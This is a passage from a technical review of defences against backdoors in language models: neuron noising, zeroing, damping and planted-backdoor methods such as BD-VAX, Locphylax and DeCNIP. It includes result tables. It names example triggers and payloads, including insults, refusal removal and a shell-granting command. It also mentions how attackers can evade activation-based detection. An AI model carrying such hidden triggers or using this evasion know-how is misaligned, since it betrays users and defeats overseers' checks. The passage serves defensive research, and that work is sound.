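BD-VAX therefore disables neurons and retrains, but retraining alone does little against the backdoor. Li and Kim tested five attacks that make Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse ordinary requests, with an average ASR of 82 per cent. Fine-tuning alone left the ASR at 83 per cent, while the full method reduced it to 7 per cent. Fine-pruning, which selects neurons by their behaviour on clean inputs and then retrains, left it at 46 per cent, so the choice of neurons seems to matter. On the larger model, BD-VAX still left an ASR of 26 per cent.

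Li and Kim interpret the high-scoring neurons as a "signature" common to all backdoors, but their own test of the score suggests that the useful neurons are those that planted backdoors change a lot, whether or not they change them in the same way. They applied the score to a refusal backdoor stored in an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. Ranking neurons by the size of the change alone reduced the ASR from 100 to 10 per cent. Ranking by consistency of direction alone left it at 77 per cent, and combining the two left it at 11 per cent. Using several variants helped, since a single variant left the ASR at 41 per cent.

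The planted backdoors also resembled the hidden ones. In Li and Kim's worked example, the attacker's trigger "BadMagic" produces "You are stupid!", and the defender plants triggers such as "PurpleWolf", which produces "You are garbage!", and "RedGhost", which produces "You are trash!". To see how much this resemblance mattered, they took the neurons they had located for the "BadMagic" insult backdoor and reset the same neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat models with other backdoors.

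| Hidden trigger | Hidden payload | ASR before | ASR with neurons located for this attack | ASR with neurons located for the "BadMagic" insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Discussing OpenAI" | Insults | 13.7% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| "Current year: 2024" | Insults | 4.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any one of three phrases | Insults | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Three phrases together | Insults | 60.0% | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| "BadMagic" | Refusals | 98.8% | 7.5% | 84.3% |

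Targeting the located neurons also worked against backdoors with other triggers as long as the payload was an insult, although three of the four insult backdoors were weak to begin with. It barely worked when the payload was a refusal, even though the trigger was the same. The defender therefore doesn't need to know the trigger, but has to guess the type of payload. They could plant a set of backdoors for every payload they can think of, but each set takes twelve training runs, and this would still miss payloads they hadn't considered.

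BD-VAX resets a share of neurons more than a thousand times as large as the share Sophos noised. Another of Li and Kim's experiments suggests why a defense may need to reset so many. They undid the changes that poisoning had made to consecutive MLP blocks of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the backdoor survived unless they restored at least 12 of the 32 blocks. If hidden backdoors are usually this redundant, one that shares only a few neurons with a planted backdoor would probably survive the loss of those neurons.

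The location also depends on the model. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, disabling MLP neurons was not enough, and Li and Kim had to disable attention heads too. With 40 per cent of the MLP part of an adapter disabled, also disabling two heads left an ASR of 53 per cent, and disabling eight left 8 per cent. They could measure this because they knew the hidden trigger. A real defender would have to choose the number of heads by testing on planted backdoors, and hope that the same number worked on the hidden one.

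### Planting can move the hidden backdoor

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, found signs that a hidden backdoor can move when the defender plants others. The designs described so far assume that it stays in place. The paper's method, Locphylax, also uses planted backdoors but doesn't disable any neurons.

The defender first trains two backdoors into the suspect model. In Lin and colleagues' case study, the triggers are "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and both lead to the same harmless answer, "What can I say". An extra penalty during training pulls together the model's final-layer representations of the two triggers. The defender then retrains the model to answer normally when either planted trigger appears.

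After the planting stage, the attacker's trigger also tended to produce "What can I say". Lin and colleagues call this "answer overwriting". They argue that all the backdoors now lead to one response, so retraining the model to give a normal answer instead removes the hidden backdoor along with the planted ones.

The tests of Locphylax used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The hidden trigger was a short word, a phrase or a passage of Shakespeare. The payload was trivial, as the model only added "Aha" before its answer. Locphylax reduced the average ASR from 97 to 4.41 per cent, compared with 74 per cent after fine-tuning on clean data alone, and average accuracy on clean reviews did not fall. It also reduced the ASR to between 0 and 8.25 per cent for backdoors that attackers had created by editing weights or by corrupting the feedback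 used in reinforcement learning. The backdoors created through corrupted feedback made the model comply with harmful requests.

The method did less well when the trigger was a grammatical pattern, a request that opens with an adverb. In that test, 23 per cent of attacks still succeeded. Both planted triggers are strings that look out of place in a prompt, so the retraining may partly teach the model to ignore such strings, which would not help against a grammatical pattern. However, this test also used a different payload and dataset from the film reviews, so the weaker result may not be due to the trigger alone.

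Lin and colleagues then tested which attention heads the hidden backdoor depended on before and after planting. They replaced the learned attention of one head at a time with uniform attention and recorded how far the ASR fell. In a model whose backdoor came from corrupted feedback, disrupting heads in layers 5 and 11 cut the ASR by 97 per cent before planting but by only about 20 per cent afterwards. The sensitive layers after planting were 4, 6 and 7, where disruption cut the ASR by 85 to 96 per cent.

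If neurons behave like these heads, planting backdoors can move the hidden backdoor to different neurons, and a search after planting finds the new ones. Disabling those neurons could still work in the model that contains the planted backdoors. BD-VAX, however, disables them in the original suspect model, where the hidden backdoor still uses its old neurons. Its success against matching payloads suggests that planting does not always move the hidden backdoor, and Locphylax's training penalty may make a move more likely.

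### When removing one backdoor weakens another

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied sharing between backdoors by removing one from a model that contained eight and testing the other seven. They used six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger consisted of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The payloads were a switch to French or German, a positive or negative tone, all capitals or all lower case, and the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE".

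To remove a backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained the model for 20 more steps on web text, inserting the trigger into 1 per cent of the samples and leaving the text after it unchanged. This taught the model to ignore the trigger. The method is also a form of retraining, with no step that selects or disables neurons.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors working, so the model was not simply forgetting them. The ASRs of the fixed-sentence backdoors, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE", stayed near 100 per cent when other kinds of backdoor were removed, and removing the Bob backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of style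 does. This could matter in practice, because a malicious command with fixed wording, like the one in Hu and colleagues' models, is arguably more like a fixed sentence than a switch to French.

To explain which backdoors fall together, they compared the internal changes that each removal causes. For every attention head and MLP block $\ell$, they measured how far its activation shifted on prompts containing the trigger of backdoor $b$. They did this once for the removal of $b$ itself, giving an average shift $\bar d_b^{(\ell)}$, and once for the removal of another backdoor $b'$, giving $\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$. The cross activation shift distance is the sum of the differences:

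$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b}=\sum_{\ell}\left|\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}-\bar d_b^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

In an invented example, a model has three components. On prompts with the French trigger, removing the French backdoor shifts the components by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.40, and removing the German one shifts them by 0.28, 0.06 and 0.35. The distance between the two sets of shifts is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.08. If removing the Bob backdoor shifts the components by 0.02, 0.20 and 0.10 on the same prompts, its distance from the French backdoor is 0.73. Removing the German backdoor should therefore also remove the French one, but removing the Bob backdoor should not.

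The real models followed this pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between the distance and the remaining ASR averaged 0.93 across the eight backdoors. A correlation of 1 would mean that a larger distance always went with a higher ASR. The relationship looked like a threshold. The French backdoor's ASR stayed high until the distance fell to a certain point, then dropped sharply.

The correlation is strong, but a defender cannot use it to predict whether a hidden backdoor will be removed, because computing the distance requires the trigger and a successful removal to compare with. The measure also captures the size of each component's shift but not its direction, so two removals with similar profiles could change the model differently. Part of the correlation may reflect progress within each run, since Bouger and colleagues measured both quantities at successive training steps.

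Like Lin and colleagues, they propose planting backdoors and then removing them, which should also weaken hidden ones. This defence works only if the removal also affects backdoors from an earlier stage of training. The Gaperon models can be used to test this, because their developers inserted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the others afterwards. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing the later lower-case backdoor reduced the ASRs of the older French and German ones.

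But all eight triggers followed the same template, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore the template. They also tried replacing the trigger for positive text with ten owl emoji. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji one. They attribute the weak result to their choice of pair, since these two payloads had not been among the most closely linked. It is still unclear how much transfer would remain if the attacker's trigger looked nothing like the defender's.

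### Searching for a substitute trigger

DeCNIP needs a trigger to apply its activation thresholds, so it searches for one. Li and colleagues start from a short, meaningless string and repeatedly swap tokens, keeping changes that bring the model's output on harmful requests closer to its output on benign ones. They do this because real triggers make harmful and benign requests look alike inside the model. Strings that draw out enough harmful answers become substitute triggers. The defender attaches these to harmful requests, uses the thresholds to flag neurons, and damps the flagged neurons.

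The strings are mostly garbled fragments of words and code, with little or no relation in meaning to the real triggers, but they work about as well. Li and colleagues tested the strings on 712 harmful requests in five models, each backdoored in four ways, and also reported how well the real triggers worked after the damping. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows.

| Attack | ASR, real trigger | Average ASR, found strings | ASR, real trigger after damping |
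|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | 73.2% | 81.9% | 0.1% |
| VPI | 78.5% | 75.4% | 0.1% |
| Sleeper Agent | 82.1% | 85.0% | 0.7% |
| JailbreakEdit | 24.4% | 26.5% | 0.0% |

Across all five models, the average attack success rate of the real triggers fell from 65 to 2.5 per cent. At least in these models, the real trigger therefore also depends on the neurons located with a found string.

It is less clear whether the search found the backdoor. In all four attacks, the backdoor makes the model stop refusing harmful requests, but a model can also stop refusing without having a backdoor. DeCNIP adapts its search from GCG, a method for finding strings that make ordinary safety-trained models comply with harmful requests. A string that DeCNIP finds could therefore be a jailbreak that would have worked on the model before anyone tampered with it.

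The results for Qwen3-8B count against this explanation. If the strings exploited a weakness of the original model, they should work about equally well whichever backdoor the model had. Instead, their success rose and fell with that of the real trigger and was far lower for JailbreakEdit than for the other attacks. Li and colleagues discarded strings that scored well below the real trigger, which explains why none did much worse, but the procedure did not prevent the JailbreakEdit strings from reaching 80 per cent.

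An intermediate possibility is that implanting a backdoor weakens a model's refusals in general, by an amount that depends on the attack, so that many odd strings can break them. Some of Li and colleagues' other tests fit this account. In a Llama-2-7B-Chat model with the trigger "BadMagic", the full trigger worked on 70 per cent of 50 harmful questions, the fragment "Bad" on 34 per cent and "gic" on 32 per cent. A backdoor like this has many effective triggers, so a search could find one without getting near the original.

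Even if damping the neurons restores refusals, the string found by the search could be an ordinary jailbreak rather than the real trigger. If both work by making harmful requests look benign inside the model, they may well act through some of the same neurons, and damping those would restore refusals in either case. A better test would be to run the search on the same model before and after implanting the backdoor. If the search succeeded equally often both times, finding a string would not be evidence of a backdoor.

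A defender who only wants the model to refuse harmful requests may not care which explanation is right, but the answer matters more for other payloads. The search requires requests that the model ought to refuse, so it can't be used if the payload is a security flaw in a program or an insult in reply to a harmless question.

Li and colleagues' tests also helped the search by accepting any string that achieved at least 90 per cent of the real trigger's ASR, which a defender without the trigger would not know. In the benchmark in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably brought out the backdoors themselves. An attacker can also target the step after the search by training a model to have the same activations on poisoned samples as a clean model, as *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes. Thresholds on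 activation changes might then detect little, even with the right trigger.

### Steering the model without a trigger

A defender can search for a direction in the model's activation space instead of searching for text. Adding a vector to the activations while the model runs, known as steering, can change the model's behaviour without changing the prompt. If adding some direction made the model produce the payload on clean inputs, the defender could look for the neurons whose outputs contribute to that direction.

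This has worked on simple backdoors. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* reports that steering vectors trained without supervision detected backdoors in an arithmetic task in a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed the defender also knew the payload, and tried to work out the trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, because a direction for an arbitrary string would be hard to interpret. They trained steering vectors to produce the payload without using any triggered prompts, then compared the vectors with sparse-autoencoder features to see which concepts they resembled. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

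Any method of this kind needs a comparison with random directions, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes, and a researcher could easily mistake the odd behaviour for a backdoor. If a direction built without the trigger does no better than random ones at producing the payload, the defender has no reason to think the neurons that write along it belong to the backdoor.

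## Noising, zeroing and damping a neuron

A defender who has a list of suspect neurons still has to choose how to disable them. Neuron $n$ adds the vector $a_n\,w_n^{\text{down}}$ to the residual stream, and each of the usual operations puts a different vector in its place:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{noising:}\quad & (a_n+\varepsilon)\,w_n^{\text{down}},\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\\
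\text{zeroing:}\quad & 0\\
\text{averaging:}\quad & \bar a_n\,w_n^{\text{down}}\\
\text{damping:}\quad & \alpha\,a_n\,w_n^{\text{down}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ is drawn here from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The term $\bar a_n$ is the neuron's mean activation over a sample of reference text. The factor $\alpha$ lies between 0, which zeroes the neuron, and 1, which leaves it unchanged.

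Suppose a neuron's gate input is 1 on a clean token and 3 on a triggered one, and its up input is 1 on both. Its activations are 0.73 and 2.86, and later layers can detect the trigger from the difference of 2.13. The neuron's average activation over ordinary text is 0.70.

| Operation | Clean token | Triggered token | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 2.86 | 2.13 |
| Noise, σ = 1 (draws of +0.6 and −0.4) | 1.33 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
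| Noise, σ = 10 (draws of +4.1 and −6.3) | 4.83 | −3.44 | −8.27 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Up or down vector × 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Gate vector × 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Noise of this kind hides the signal without removing it. If a later layer had to detect the trigger from this neuron alone, using a cut-off halfway between 0.73 and 2.86, it would be wrong 14 per cent of the time with σ = 1 and 46 per cent of the time with σ = 10, which is close to guessing. But noise that strong also adds a disturbance more than ten times the neuron's usual activation to every clean token.

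Zeroing a neuron completely removes the difference between its activations on triggered and clean inputs, but zero may be far from the neuron's normal range. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. If a neuron's activation is usually near 5, the layers above have adapted to that value, and zeroing it disturbs them on every input. Replacing the activation with its average over a reference text also removes the difference, while preserving the neuron's typical contribution. The reference text should be free of triggers, or the average will carry some of the backdoor's signal into every input. Another option is to search for the constant that does the least harm to the model's predictions.

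Damping leaves part of the gap, which may be enough to set off the backdoor. The size of the reduction depends on which vector the defender damps. The activation is proportional to the up input, so multiplying the up vector by 0.1 leaves 10 per cent of the triggered activation. The gate input passes through the SiLU function first, and multiplying the gate vector by 0.1 leaves 6 per cent. Damping both vectors leaves 0.6 per cent.

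### What the Sophos team noised

Neither the text of Vörös's slides nor the abstract of the paper by Vörös and colleagues specifies whether the team added noise to activations or weights, what distribution the noise came from, or how strong it was. The slide headed "Noising" has no other text. The abstract gives a "noise level" of about 0.00002 for Pythia, but this is the share of neurons noised.

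If the noise in the experiment was very strong, it effectively destroyed the neurons, and zeroing them might have worked as well. If it was weak, the backdoors must have depended on fairly precise activations. Comparing noising, zeroing and averaging on the same neurons would help to settle whether the noise itself contributed anything.

"Noising" can mean adding a random number directly to a component's activation, but researchers also use the word for replacing the activation with one computed from a corrupted input. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines noise ablation as adding noise to the model's input, running the model, and copying the component's resulting activation into the original run.

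### Edits at run time and edits to the weights

A defender can use a hook, which is code that intercepts a value during the computation and replaces it, to change activations while the model runs. Hooks are convenient for experiments because they leave the stored weights unchanged, but this also means that anyone who loads the model without the hook still has the backdoor.

A permanent edit changes the weights saved in the model file. To zero a neuron permanently, the defender can set any one of its gate, up and down vectors to zero, since any of these changes makes the neuron's contribution zero. Damping is just as simple, and DeCNIP damps neurons by multiplying weights in the stored model.

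Fixing a neuron at its average activation $\bar a_n$ takes more work than zeroing it. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) notes that fixing a neuron at a constant is equivalent to removing it and adjusting the biases of the next layer. In a gated MLP, the adjustment adds the fixed vector $\bar a_n\,w_n^{\text{down}}$ to the block's output. Llama models have no bias there, so the defender would have to add one.

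A hook can draw new noise for every token, and later attention heads may recover part of the signal by averaging over positions. Noise in the weights is drawn once, so the neuron's altered response to a given input is always the same. Li and Kim's reset, which gives neurons random starting weights, is an extreme version of adding noise to the weights. A defender can also remove a whole direction from the weights, which changes many neurons at once.

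### The cost of each replacement value

According to *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024), disabling a neuron can harm the model in two ways. The model loses the information the neuron provided, and the replacement value may push later layers into unusual states. When the replacement value is a constant, the choice of constant affects only the second kind of harm.

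They tested this on attention neurons, the individual values in the attention heads' outputs. In Mistral 7B, they replaced a random half of these neurons and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly.

| Replacement value | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.1% |
| Most common activation | 51.3% |
| Average | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Activations from random characters | 27.0% |
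| Activations from random tokens | 26.1% |
| Activations from generated text | 17.9% |

Replacing activations with zero worked almost as well as replacing them with their average because most attention neurons have activations centred on zero. The last three methods lowered performance by another 20 to 30 points, even though they removed the same neurons. Like these methods, noising feeds later layers values unrelated to the input, so it is probably the most damaging operation per neuron. The damage may still be slight when a defender noises only two neurons in every 100,000. Pochinkov and colleagues avoided MLP neurons because the activation function in MLP layers favours positive values, so the ranking might differ for those neurons.

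*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in image classifiers, setting a neuron's output to zero did significantly less damage than replacing it with its average. This is likely because the neurons in those networks output exactly zero when inactive, so zero is a normal value for them.

Averaging can also strengthen a backdoor. In the toy models of *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models*, a trigger makes the model write negative text. Replacing the output of any one of the three MLP blocks with its average over trigger-free text eliminated the payload. But doing the same to the second layer's attention module raised the share of negative words among the ten most likely next words from 23 to 63 per cent in one model and from 35 to 44 per cent in another, apparently because that module had been suppressing the payload.

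### How far to damp

Li and colleagues varied DeCNIP's damping factor from 0 to 1 in three models. Their figures match their results for VPI, the attack triggered by "Discussing OpenAI". The coding score is the percentage of problems that the model solves at the first attempt on HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

| α | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR | Coding | Qwen3-8B: ASR | Coding | Gemma-2-9B: ASR | Coding |
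|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 4.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.7% | 12.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 47.9% | 4.7% | 79.3% | 4.8% | 57.4% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 48.5% | 41.7% | 79.5% | 8.6% | 59.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.3% | 48.8% | 68.5% | 80.2% | 15.0% | 59.2% |
| 1 (no edit) | 86.5% | 48.9% | 78.5% | 81.0% | 26.5% | 60.4% |

When α is 0 or 0.01, the models can hardly write a working program, so the low ASRs at those values are weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. At α = 0, Qwen3-8B scored 1.4 out of 10 on a conversation test, down from 7.3 before the edit. DeCNIP damps only about 0.1 per cent of neurons, so the flagged components must include some that the model needs for ordinary work.

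Above 0.1 the backdoor returns, faster in some models than in others. At 0.25, the attack succeeds 42 per cent of the time on Qwen3-8B but less than 2 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. A value that suppresses the backdoor in one model may therefore fail to suppress it in another.

The paper's text gives 0.1 as the default value, but its hyperparameter table lists 0.01 for every model. The table is probably wrong, since the main results for these backdoors are identical to the sweep's results at 0.1. Someone who used 0.01 would get a Llama model that solves 4.5 per cent of the coding problems instead of 48 per cent.

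The models' collapse between damping factors of 0.1 and 0.01 is odd. Going from 1 to 0.1 removes 90 per cent of a damped weight and lowers the coding test score by at most 3 points, but removing another 9 per cent ruins the model. Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to suppressing neurons that the model needs for general tasks, which does not explain why a tenth of the weight is enough for the model to work. Some flagged components may carry very large values on all text, so that even a tenth of the value is enough. If so, setting those components to their average might preserve the model better than damping them almost to zero.

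### Which weights to edit

Li and colleagues also tested whether DeCNIP needs to edit all three weight matrices in each MLP block (gate, up and down). They left one matrix unedited at a time. The ASRs below appear to be for the BadEdit attack with its real trigger, because the results with all three matrices edited match those the paper reports elsewhere for that attack.

| Model | No defence | All three edited | Up left alone | Gate left alone | Down left alone |
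|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 80.4% | 5.1% | 7.1% | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 11.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 35.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.8% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

They conclude that editing all three matrices together is crucial, but editing any two gives most of the benefit. For Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, the edited versions differ by one or two of the 712 test prompts. Leaving the down matrix unedited gave the highest ASR in every model. Since the flags for that matrix do not identify single neurons, part of DeCNIP's success comes from something other than disabling individual neurons.

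Editing fewer weights sometimes harmed the model's abilities more. In Qwen2.5-7B, leaving the up matrix unedited lowered the score on everyday instructions from 67.6 to 49.1 per cent, and leaving the gate matrix unedited lowered the conversation score from 8.0 to 6.3. The edits to different matrices may partly offset one another. Li and colleagues did not test editing only one matrix, so the smallest effective edit is unknown.

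### Self-repair

Disabling the right neurons may still have less effect than you would expect from their scores, because later parts of the model can make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, then replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts.

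After the ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more to the correct answer. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the score that the ablation had removed. This compensation happens within a single run of the model, with no change to the weights.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They measured it in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the correct token's logit even rose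 after the ablation.

One cause is normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, from $S$ to $S'$, so the division magnifies everything that remains. If $D$ is the head's direct contribution and its replacement contributes nothing, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}-\frac{S}{S'}\,D .$$

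Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for up to about 30 per cent of self-repair. They advise against zeroing because it changes the vector's size the most.

This form of repair matters less for a backdoor than one might expect from the figures. In models such as Llama, the division multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can raise the payload token's logit but cannot move that token back into first place after an edit has pushed it out.

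Other components can compensate when one is removed. Rushing and Nanda found MLP neurons that partly cancel a head's output, and that cancel less when the head is removed. If a head adds 1 to a logit and these neurons subtract 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. But the neurons responsible change from prompt to prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16 per cent of tokens, so a defender could not simply add a fixed set of repair neurons to the list of neurons to target.

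Neither study used backdoored models or ablated single MLP neurons, but similar repair could keep a backdoor working after an edit made in one step. Suppose the payload's first token leads the best harmless token by 3 logits, and the suspect neurons contribute 4 to that lead. Without repair, disabling them would put the harmless token ahead by 1. If the model restored 70 per cent of the lost 4 logits, the payload's token would still lead by 1.8. A gradient score might not reveal this, because a backup component may respond only when the neurons are disabled.

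Self-repair may be one reason the refusal backdoor in Yu and colleagues' Llama model survived the loss of its four highest-scoring heads, though other heads may already have been doing the same job. A defender who knows the trigger can disable some neurons, score the edited model again and repeat until the payload disappears. A defender who has only planted backdoors to test on can remove those the same way, but the hidden backdoor may have different backups.

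Rushing and Nanda's tentative explanation is that an early component writes a signal that a task needs doing, and the first later component able to do it responds and marks the task as done. If that component is missing, the signal remains and another component further on responds to it. If a backdoor worked this way, disabling the neurons that write the payload would leave the trigger's signal for other neurons to respond to, so it would be better to disable the neurons that detect the trigger.

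## Results of noising and pruning on backdoored models

The Sophos team introduced the idea of removing a language model's backdoors by noising its neurons. They presented it in late 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, and at Black Hat Europe. DeCNIP, which damps neurons instead, provides a much larger set of results. Both groups report that changing a tiny share of the network nearly eliminates backdoors, but they tested different kinds of backdoor and measured success differently.

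### The Sophos experiments

Each Sophos backdoor links a fixed trigger text to a fixed payload text. The two payloads on Vörös's slides are a Linux command that replaces a login-blocking program with a working command shell, and the sentence "You should kill all human beings!". Each payload is paired with two of the four dissimilar triggers listed earlier. To explain the danger, Vörös also shows the film quotation "To infinity and beyond!!" followed by a line of Python that erases the computer's disk.

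The results below are from Vörös and colleagues, who took two measurements on Pythia and Llama 2 models after noising. The first, unigram recall, is the share of the payload's words that still appear in the output when the trigger is present. The second, LAMBADA, tests how well the model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Model | Share of neurons noised | Recall of payload words | Drop in LAMBADA accuracy |
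|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.002% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 2 | 0.0013% | 5% | 3.5% |

The abstract does not give the model sizes, so the number of neurons is uncertain, but it must be small. The share would be four or five of the 352,000 neurons in Llama-2-7B, and only about 30 neurons in the 70-billion-parameter version. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, it would be about ten.

Noising random neurons stopped the payloads only by making the model useless, so the backdoors were not so fragile that any disturbance would break them. But random neurons are an easy comparison, because most neurons matter little for any particular output. A harder test would have been to noise the same number of very active neurons not selected by the ranking. If that left the payloads intact, it would show that the ranking finds neurons specific to the backdoor, not just influential ones.

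One stated aim of the Black Hat talk was to find out when the method works. Vörös considered whether it might be limited by the model's architecture, its size, the number of backdoors in it, or the technique used to insert them. The slides summarise results using a harmonic mean, presumably of backdoor removal and LAMBADA accuracy, which is low if either score is low. A defence that removed 98 per cent of the payload but kept only 10 per cent of the accuracy would have an ordinary average of 54 per cent but a harmonic mean of 18 per cent.

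The published abstracts give no figures for any of the four limits. The Black Hat abstract says only that noising can neutralise "most Trojans in a model", which implies that some survived. The insertion technique matters most for security because attackers can choose it. If noising failed against one technique, they could simply use that one.

### How much the Sophos figures show

The two accounts of the work measure the payload differently. The CAMLIS abstract reports recall, which is the number of matching words divided by the length of the payload. The Black Hat slides describe 1-gram BLEU, a measure of precision, which divides the same number by the length of the model's output. If the payload is "Delete a folder on your computer" and the noised model writes only "Delete", precision is 100 per cent and recall is 17 per cent. If the model writes the whole payload followed by 24 other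 words, precision is 20 per cent and recall is 100 per cent. The worked example on the slides does not show which measure the team used, because the payload and the output both contain six tokens, so both measures give 0.33.

Recall suits the purpose better, since a complete malicious command is dangerous whatever text follows it. But average recall can hide a backdoor that still works. A figure of 5 per cent could mean that every backdoor still produces a word or two of its command, or that one in twenty produces the whole command and the others produce none of it. In the second case, the surviving command could still erase a user's disk. The ASR would have distinguished these cases.

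LAMBADA accuracy is also a narrow test of what the model has kept. In the slides' example, a woman sees a painting that reminds her of her grandfather's house, and the model has to supply the word "house". A model can do this well and still be unable to write a working program or follow a long instruction. In Li and colleagues' results for DeCNIP, setting the damping factor to zero almost eliminated Gemma-2-9B's ability to write programs but lowered its score on everyday instructions only from 69 to 66 per cent.

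The type of backdoor may matter even more. A fixed trigger followed by a fixed payload is much like a memorised passage, and noise could stop the model from reciting it by changing a single early word. A backdoor that removes refusals has no fixed text to interrupt, so an edit has to restore the refusals. Editing a handful of neurons might therefore be enough to remove the Sophos backdoors but not backdoors that remove refusals.

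Gallagher promised a full report after Black Hat Europe, but one does not seem to have appeared. Sophos AI's website lists Vörös and colleagues' CAMLIS work as a presentation. The low recall figures and the random control are reasonable evidence that a few neurons can matter a great deal to this kind of backdoor, but they are not enough to establish how reliably the method works on other backdoors.

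### DeCNIP's results

Li and colleagues tested DeCNIP against four attacks on each of five models. All four attacks make the model comply with harmful requests. BadEdit and JailbreakEdit edit the weights directly, while VPI and Sleeper Agent use fine-tuning.

The 712 test requests came from two public collections and were separate from those used to locate the neurons. An attack counted as successful only if one classifier labeled the answer unsafe and another labeled it as following the request. This is stricter than checking that the answer contains no refusal phrase, because incoherent answers don't count as compliance.

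The researchers compared DeCNIP with seven other defences:

- Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, in the hope of disrupting the backdoor.
- CleanGen uses a second model to check and replace suspicious tokens as the first one writes.
- CROW, which Min, Pham and colleagues introduced in *CROW* (2025), fine-tunes the model so that its internal state changes more smoothly from layer to layer.
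- Safety fine-tuning trains the model on a dataset meant to make it safer.
- Compression pruning deletes weights to make a model smaller and was not designed to remove backdoors.
- PURE and a gradient-based method prune the model specifically to remove backdoors.

The table gives each model's average ASR over the four attacks. The last column averages the coding scores of all the models, as a rough check on whether a defence has broken them.

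| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Mean ASR | Mean coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 81.1% | 30.0% | 67.9% | 64.6% | 65.2% | 52% |
| Quantisation | 70.7% | 55.2% | 12.7% | 55.7% | 67.0% | 52.3% | 50% |
| CROW | 52.4% | 56.9% | 17.6% | 48.8% | 47.3% | 44.6% | 50% |
| CleanGen | 39.3% | 55.3% | 6.9% | 37.9% | 50.1% | 37.9% | 51% |
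| PURE | 20.9% | 58.9% | 14.4% | 30.8% | 34.2% | 31.8% | 11% |
| Gradient-based pruning | 28.0% | 50.1% | 13.4% | 31.0% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 16% |
| Compression pruning | 20.9% | 37.0% | 25.6% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 54.1% | 52.7% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 3.1% | 22.6% | 32% |
| DeCNIP, real triggers | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 51% |

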